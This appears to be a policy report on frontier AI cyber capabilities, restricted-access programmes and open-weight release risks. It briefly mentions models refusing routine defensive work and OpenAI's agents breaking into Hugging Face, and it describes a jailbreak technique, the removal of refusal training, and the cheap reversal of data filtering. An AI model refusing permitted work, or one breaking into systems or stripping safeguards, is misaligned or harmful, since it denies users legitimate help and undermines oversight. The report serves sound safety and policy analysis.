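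In November Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. But Martin (2026) reports, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that although discoveries of weaknesses had surged, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. The NCSC believes defenders will keep a structural advantage because they control the systems under attack and can change them.

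These government assessments are a useful check on the companies' accounts, but they have gaps too. A victim's records may show that someone broke in without showing whether a person or a model gave the commands, and often only the model's provider can tell.

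## The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Account monitoring usually catches attackers only after they have started work. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to keep attackers from getting a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the model too good at breaking into software for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had a comparable model.

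### Why the content of a request reveals so little

Attackers and defenders do the same work to find a flaw in a program. Suppose a program reserves space for a 100-character name but never checks the length of the name it receives. An attacker and a defender both have to find the missing check and work out what a longer name would do. The defender then writes a correction, called a patch, while the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

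A developer could let its model find and patch software flaws but not write exploits. However, defenders write exploits too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing. A patch can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw is before everyone has installed the patch.

Whether a user has permission to test a piece of code distinguishes defenders from attackers better than the content of their requests does, but a model can't verify who owns the code. Much of the world's important software is open source, so anyone can download it and present it as their own project. Developers have therefore started limiting who may use their strongest models.

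### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, announced the restricted release. Eleven other organisations joined at the start, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

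Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Anthropic wanted to release models of this strength to everyone eventually, once it could block their most dangerous outputs. In June it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. It said then that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge.

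### Claude Fable 5 and its suspension

Days later, on June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters sent requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had deliberately made the cybersecurity filters broad, like those for biology. Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing members, did not have the cybersecurity filters.

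Anthropic reported that the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress in the company's early tests of offensive hacking. In a competition, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

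On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific reasons. The company understood the government was worried about a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

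Defenders make the same request every day. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This argument from marginal risk is fairly strong if the facts are right, but the public has to rely mainly on the company's account of them.

The government first let some American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the order on June 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that the filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The company said government testers had found the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why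 a suspension of nearly three weeks was justified.

### OpenAI's trusted access programme

OpenAI responded to similar risks by admitting more people. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, begun in early 2026, gives users more capability as they complete more verification. In April it added new tiers, and users approved for the highest would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A stronger successor followed in May as a limited preview. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the company's aim as "democratizing AI-powered defense".

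A wider programme helps more defenders but is harder to keep attackers out of. Suppose each approved account has a 0.1% chance of belonging to an attacker or being taken over by one. With 40 accounts, there is about a 4% chance that at least one is compromised. With 10,000 accounts, the company should expect about ten compromised accounts. It can therefore rely mostly on choosing members carefully in a small programme, but in a large one it also has to monitor what they do.

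### The theory of differential access

Both programmes are forms of differential access, which means distributing a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, applies the term to Glasswing. Differential access goes further than ordinary misuse prevention because developers are expected to get capabilities to defenders, who may lack the money or skill to adopt them, as well as to keep attackers out.

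How widely a developer should share a model depends partly on how dangerous the model is. The developer can promote a low-risk tool to everyone and even subsidise it. For a riskier model, it can vet applicants and control which functions they use. For the most dangerous capabilities, it can refuse access by default and make a few exceptions, or run the model itself and give defenders only the results.

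The choice also depends on how many people rely on a defender and how safely it can handle the model. A large software supplier does well on both counts, and one of its repairs can protect millions of customers. A rural hospital is just as important to its patients, but it may have no security staff, and a thief could steal its login details. Independent researchers protect few systems of their own but often find flaws in widely used software.

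Advocates warn that attackers may steal a restricted model or build their own, and that defenders who never had access would then face abilities they had not prepared for.

### How Anthropic vets defenders

By October Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which cover its Mythos models and less capable ones. The middle tier's name refers to a red team, a group that tests an organisation's systems by attacking them with permission.

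| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

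An individual has to show government identification and may have to take a live photograph. A testing firm applying for the middle tier needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for clients. The US government helps review every application for the top tier. Even approved users are forbidden to use the models for extortion or mass destruction of data, and the models may still wrongly refuse their requests.

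Like the checks on biologists, these checks can't show what applicants will do once approved, so Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data.

Some legitimate defenders will fail Anthropic's verification for reasons that have little to do with their conduct. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. A private company is therefore judging foreign legal systems, which governments usually do through export controls. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this control over access as a new centre of power, because security firms now compete partly on which models they can use.

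### What happens to small defenders

An organisation with no security specialists gains little from permission to use a specialist's tool. Price also matters. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the technology research company Forrester, argues that requiring both approval and a large budget widened the gap between well-protected organisations and the rest.

In August Anthropic began giving more defenders the results of the model's work without giving them direct access to it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can use Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into products that hospitals and utilities already use.

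This is probably the most promising option for small defenders, because it requires less skill from them and gives an attacker much less control over what the model does. An attacker could still upload someone else's code and use the list of flaws, so the product has to check who owns the code it scans. It also doesn't solve the shortage of time among the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of free model use to help secure open-source projects, but someone still has to review each patch.

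### How large was Mythos's advantage?

Restricting a model achieves more if it is far more capable than the models attackers can already get. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, found that Mythos solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence of how Mythos would perform against well-protected companies.

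Mythos's lead soon looked small. On April 30, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had released it only about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

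The 2.8-point difference doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was better, because it is smaller than the gap between AISI's two figures for Mythos, 73% and 68.6%. AISI had also tested an early version of Mythos. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time if the models were equally good. But the newer Mythos also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before.

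Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the tests measure how well models write exploits. Epoch AI estimates that the version of Mythos given to Glasswing members was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Tests that nearly every strong model passes had made the two models look closer than they were.

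Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, software for transferring data, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools. This tempers the larger claims about Mythos, but curl gets far more scrutiny than ordinary business software and may have had few flaws left for any tool to find.

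Overall, the evidence supports restricting exploit writing more than restricting the search for flaws. Anthropic's restrictions roughly follow this distinction, since its public models may still look for weaknesses in a user's own code.

### The argument that restrictions miss the system

Restricting a model does less to prevent harm if other software can make weaker models dangerous. Riegler and colleagues, most of them at research institutes in Oslo, argue that offensive ability depends on the whole system, including the model, how people prompt it and the harness. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, divides up its work and checks its results. They conclude that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient.

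In one experiment, a very small model searched a program of about 550 lines for nine planted flaws. The model ran inside a harness with conventional testing tools and hand-made test inputs, and the combined system found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-made parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws and pointed to the right lines for only two.

The model contributed almost nothing to this result, which clearly shows that a score for a whole system can credit the model with work the harness did. The result is weaker evidence that a good harness can replace Mythos. The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the harness to find those particular nine flaws, as they acknowledge, and someone attacking unfamiliar software has no list of known flaws to tune against.

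They cite better evidence from a separate project called AgentFlow. On one set of computing tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow also improved a harness automatically and used it with an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a major web browser, two of them critical. The search used 192 specialised chips for a week. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $65,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a criminal group or a government.

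In a second experiment, on measuring jailbreaks, Riegler and colleagues had small models send 225 attacks each to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded. An AI judge rated 40% of the attacks on Claude successful, but a researcher who read those answers found no usable harmful content in any. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%. Only one person read the answers, though automated graders using a published scale also found a large gap between the models. A government that relied on the judge's scores could restrict a model whose apparent failures were mostly refusals in an unusual format.

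At the time of the June suspension, nobody had an agreed way to measure how much the reported jailbreak added to what public tools could do. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, on which a jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool gives an equivalent result with similar effort. By Anthropic's account, the June technique would probably have scored 0, which is a reason for someone other than the affected company to control the scale.

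### Objections and replies

Defenders of restrictions say that restrictions gain time even if they can't contain a capability permanently. Riegler and colleagues accept this but think the time applies to particular attacks on particular products, since GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos within weeks. Their point about rival models is strong, but a few months can matter a lot to a company repairing a known flaw. Epoch AI's estimate also suggests that the final version of Mythos was further ahead than the early comparison implied.

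Another objection is that building a good harness takes expertise that most attackers lack, so restricting the model still stops them. Riegler and colleagues reply that policy is mainly aimed at states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can copy a harness once somebody publishes it. They understate the risk from less skilled people. Lone individuals were already running largely automated attacks in 2026, and a model that did an expert's work would let more people do the same. A stronger model also helps skilled groups by saving them labour.

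The most difficult objection comes from the paper's own reasoning. A developer can test only the prompts and harnesses it thinks of, so its results show the minimum a model can do, and someone with a better harness may get more out of it. Riegler and colleagues admit that this uncertainty is the best argument for restricting access before release. They propose that developers publish their test conditions and that outside evaluators get the resources to test more thoroughly. They would also require whoever builds the harness, a role that current law doesn't clearly cover, to assess the complete system. Attackers would ignore this requirement, so it could only supplement restrictions on the model.

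### Wrongful refusals during an attack

CSO reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tried Fable 5 soon after its launch and found that it passed his routine work on detecting and investigating attacks to the older model. This was one specialist's initial trial, but it fits Anthropic's admission that the filters were too broad.

Earlier models sometimes refused outright. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Code to explain a malicious program that targeted Claude Code's own users. The tool blocked the request and linked to the verification programme. Explaining an existing attack tends to help the defender more than the attacker. The victim needs to know quickly what the program has stolen, while the attacker who wrote it usually understands it already. One reason to block such requests is that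 the attacker might still use the explanation to improve the program.

Commercial models reportedly refused to help Hugging Face's responders analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. This is plausible, since Anthropic says its filters may interrupt malware analysis by users outside its verification programme, but confirming it would require a record of the requests and the models' replies.

Verification helps only if an organisation has it before an attack begins, because even the two-day target for the lowest tier is too slow for anyone who needs to contain an intruder immediately. Hospitals and small companies are the least likely to have applied in advance, so a provider could offer them temporary access during an emergency, limited to explaining malicious code and blocking the intruder's routes. Attackers would try to fake emergencies, but they would gain much less from this help than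 from an exploit.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone repairs it. Maintainers had already repaired the flaws that Anthropic gave as examples when it announced Glasswing, including those in OpenBSD and the video software. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had found, and withheld the details until a fix was in place.

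Organisations can repair flaws quickly when they control the code. CyberScoop reported that users of Claude Security had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while the product still ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8. Those flaws may have been easier ones, so the figure doesn't show that Mythos was unnecessary. Open-source projects may find it harder to keep up, because many depend on volunteers or non-profit foundations that, as Anthropic notes, may lack the people and money for the work.

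Slow repairs weaken the case for giving defenders a head start. If a Glasswing member finds a flaw but nobody fixes it, an attacker whose model finds the same flaw can still exploit it. A patch also protects only the people who install it. Three security organisations predict in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that companies will be overwhelmed in the near term because attackers using AI will exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Funding maintainers may now do more good than building another model that finds flaws.

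### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026 the argument moved from access to models to research. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secret. The agency also wanted a small team to do any further research in close cooperation with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The companies' unpublished discoveries had reportedly caused the alarm, although RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, remained unbroken.

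On December 5 the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

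The case for secrecy is stronger for weaknesses in encryption than for most software flaws. A maintainer can sometimes patch a program in a day, but replacing a form of encryption means changing huge numbers of devices and services, which can take years. Publishing a method of attack before then could expose almost everyone at once. An adversary can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a method becomes available, so delay in replacing a weak system puts more messages at risk.

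The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The companies could warn people which systems to replace while withholding the method of attack. Even this warning would hint to skilled researchers where to look, but without it the public would not know what to replace.

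The NSA's role is also unclear. Its request was reportedly private, unlike the June suspension, which was a formal order that Anthropic could dispute in public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

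## Open-weight models and the removal of safeguards

Anthropic could restrict Mythos because it kept the model's weights to itself. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and most of the safeguards described so far stop working. The developer can't vet users, screen their requests or close their accounts. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who download the model can undo that training.

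### What a developer gives up

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. They can also run it without filters on private computers, where no provider sees the requests.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Suppose a developer learns three months after release that its model gives dangerous advice about a particular toxin. On a hosted service, it could add a filter to protect every later conversation, but with an open-weight model it could only publish a corrected version. The old copies would still work, and anyone who wanted the advice would have no reason to update. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the release of a dangerous open-weight model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

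Most users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so the concern is mainly about determined attackers. However, once one person has removed a model's refusals and published the result, others can download it without needing the skill themselves. People have already done this with many earlier open-weight models.

A developer that is unsure whether a hosted model is safe can start with strict limits and loosen them later, as Anthropic did with its biology filter. The developer of an open-weight model can delay release while it gathers evidence, but it can't reverse a mistaken release, so it needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand.

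### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. Weeks earlier, it had added safeguards to ChatGPT agent because of the system's possible biological capabilities. OpenAI could not enforce the same safeguards once people had downloaded gpt-oss, so it tried to estimate how dangerous the models could become if someone retrained them to cause harm. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open-weight models refused unsafe requests, which is little help in predicting what a model would do after retraining.

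In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's own best training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

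They compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. If the retrained model was no more capable than o3, it was probably below that level too. They also compared it with open-weight models that an attacker could already download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but usually not by much. In cybersecurity, retraining helped very little, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 or level with it. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing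 time badly or giving up too early, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge.

OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either area, even after retraining. Wallace and colleagues write that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

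The method is a large improvement on counting refusals, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This error is fairly safe because it makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison. More worryingly, they may have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because they used small datasets and basic tools. They also used a version of o3 with its refusals removed, to represent the most an attacker could extract from a closed model. A real attacker would have to get past o3's safeguards and might lose the account. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss would face neither problem, so similar test scores do not mean that the two models add the same risk.

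METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not publish the scores that would have put gpt-oss at the High level. Outsiders can therefore check how the model scored but not how close it came to a High rating. The thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the decision depended heavily on the fourth.

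METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to recommendations that could be carried out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its published account.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

OpenAI's second finding is an argument from marginal risk, the extra danger that a release adds to what is already available. The argument is reasonable for a single release, because if an equally capable model is already public, withholding another deprives legitimate users of it and barely hinders an attacker.

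It works much less well as a standing rule, because small increases add up and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

The baseline has already risen considerably. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below the High level in cybersecurity. About a year later, people could download a model that writes working exploits by itself. A company applying only the marginal test could now publish another such model and correctly describe the added risk as small.

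One solution is to hold the baseline constant. California's SB 53 partly does this, because its exclusion for public information covers only information available from sources other than foundation models. Under a similar rule for releases, developers would compare a model with books, search engines and human advisers, but not with earlier open-weight models. Another option is an absolute ceiling, above which a developer could not publish weights whatever its rivals had done. A ceiling would sometimes block a model that added almost nothing to what was already available. That seems acceptable for severe harms, because otherwise the least cautious developer would set the standard for everyone.

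### Filtering the training data

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its safeguards, so researchers have looked for ways to build models that lack the dangerous knowledge. The leading method is to filter that knowledge out of the training data. A little retraining can bring out what a model trained to refuse already knows, but a model trained on filtered data would have to be taught the subject.

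In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and AISI tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They trained some on the full dataset and others on filtered versions. To filter the data, they used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents about dangerous biology. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents so that the researchers could keep harmless ones. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, and filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

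The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They had to clean up the question set first, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. In a harder format that kept the models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and ordinary school and college biology.

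The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject. Earlier safeguards, added after a model's main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They also still lacked the knowledge after retraining on unrelated text, which quickly weakened the other safeguards.

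These numbers are less reassuring when converted to dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models would take less than $100 of computing. That assumes an attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model. O'Brien and colleagues think the text could be the main obstacle, since the research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. If so, the filtering protects mostly because the missing information is hard to collect, and that protection would disappear once someone shared a good dataset.

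#### Information from outside the model

Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers, and the models used them well. A different safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material, made it much harder to use the passages. But none of the defences withstood retraining combined with outside information.

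O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a passage through a search engine doesn't need a model to find it. This limits the danger but doesn't remove it, because a model can explain the passage, combine it with others and answer follow-up questions. OpenAI's tests suggest that outside information matters in practice. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the retrained gpt-oss model's improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and better use of a web browser.

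OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. This result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because reducing the amount of biology data is a much weaker measure than removing a subject. But it shows that a developer's statement that it filtered its data means little without details of what it removed and tests of the resulting model.

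#### What researchers found in 2026

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Biologists use such models in research, and developers typically publish their weights. The researchers trained models of five sizes with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering out the viral data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models, as other researchers have found in language models.

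Retraining on the missing data restored the lost ability, and the computing needed for even the largest model cost only about $80. Between the two largest models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring the ability in a model 100 times as large would cost about $8,000, which would deter a curious student but not a serious criminal group.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may not come from the missing knowledge. Their experiments on the original models covered only three runs of each kind and a short period of retraining, so they don't settle the matter. They are still a good reason not to accept filtering as proof that a model is safe to publish.

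Researchers also do not know how widely filtering applies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for more work on which capabilities filtering can suppress and how to do it on a large scale.

Other technical options are less developed. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part. The developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the complete one through trusted access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends investing in training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and singles out one called TAR as promising. O'Brien and colleagues had left TAR out of their experiments because in earlier tests it held up poorly against retraining and damaged unrelated abilities.

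### How far behind open-weight models are

The gap between open-weight and closed models determines how long defenders have before a new capability becomes available without enforceable safeguards. AISI measured this gap in cybersecurity in July 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared general and cyber abilities in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese company's model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

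| Evaluator | Open-weight model | What they compared | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber abilities | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall abilities | 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General scores | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General scores | 177 days |

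AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to be catching up in cybersecurity. But these figures cover only the closed models that companies have released. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), written by someone whose employer serves open-weight models, argues that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead and probably pulling further away.

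A gap of months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% and that Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the offensive work.

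The next Chinese model, GLM-5.3, came much closer. Z.ai, which also made GLM-5.2, announced it in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so its lead over open-weight models on this measure lasted about five months.

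In work published through Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits when open ones look dangerous. But CAISI, which doesn't sell models, had rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AISI found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of earlier open-weight models.

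By October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers this a point against banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and such attacks are hard to attribute. Anthropic could see the requests when spies misused Claude, but nobody else can see the requests of an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 privately.

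There is less public evidence about weapons. AISI's comparison covers only cybersecurity, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities. The gpt-oss tests are among the most detailed on biology, but they were run on a model from 2025. Reflection's 2026 trial included Kimi K3, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet, so it could not show how much the model helped novices.

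Attackers may not need an open-weight model if they can find a poorly protected closed one. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between leading models.

### What openness is worth

The features that make open-weight models hard to control are also useful to legitimate users. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. A laboratory can adapt one to an unusual task and rely on it not to change halfway through a study. Safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work, including research on how models work internally. *Deep Ignorance* depended on models that its researchers could retrain and publish.

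Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. The lower cost helps attackers as much as it helps small security teams that want to test their own networks.

Defenders who can't get trusted access may benefit most from open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The responders needed help immediately and could use an open-weight model without anyone's approval.

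Another argument for open weights is that they could keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works at Reflection. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing such concentration the clearest reason for openness, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Trusted access programmes make this concern more pressing.

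The best-known advocates on both sides have commercial interests. Jensen Huang wants the United States to build more open models, and his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that people need to run them. Dario Amodei favours more caution and runs Anthropic, which competes with open models.

Most of the benefits of open weights do not require every model to be open. A hospital summarising records, for example, has little use for a model that can write browser exploits. The case for openness is therefore strong for most models but weaker for the few with the most dangerous capabilities. Security research is the main exception, because defenders sometimes need the same abilities that make a model dangerous.

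### Proposed rules for release

The most widely supported proposal is to test a model after modifying it as an attacker might. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require developers to test a model after hostile retraining before they release it, and would give auditors full access to the weights. It would also cover other changes users could make, such as merging the model with another one. Such testing is expensive, and a university may not be able to afford an attack on the million-dollar scale of OpenAI's. A regulator could require the full testing only for models that exceed a set score on cheaper tests.

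Testing has to lead to a decision about whether to release the model, and a company that wants to publish it has a reason to interpret the results generously. If developers had to announce in advance which results would stop a release, outsiders could check whether they followed those rules. METR asked OpenAI to do roughly this, but OpenAI did not.

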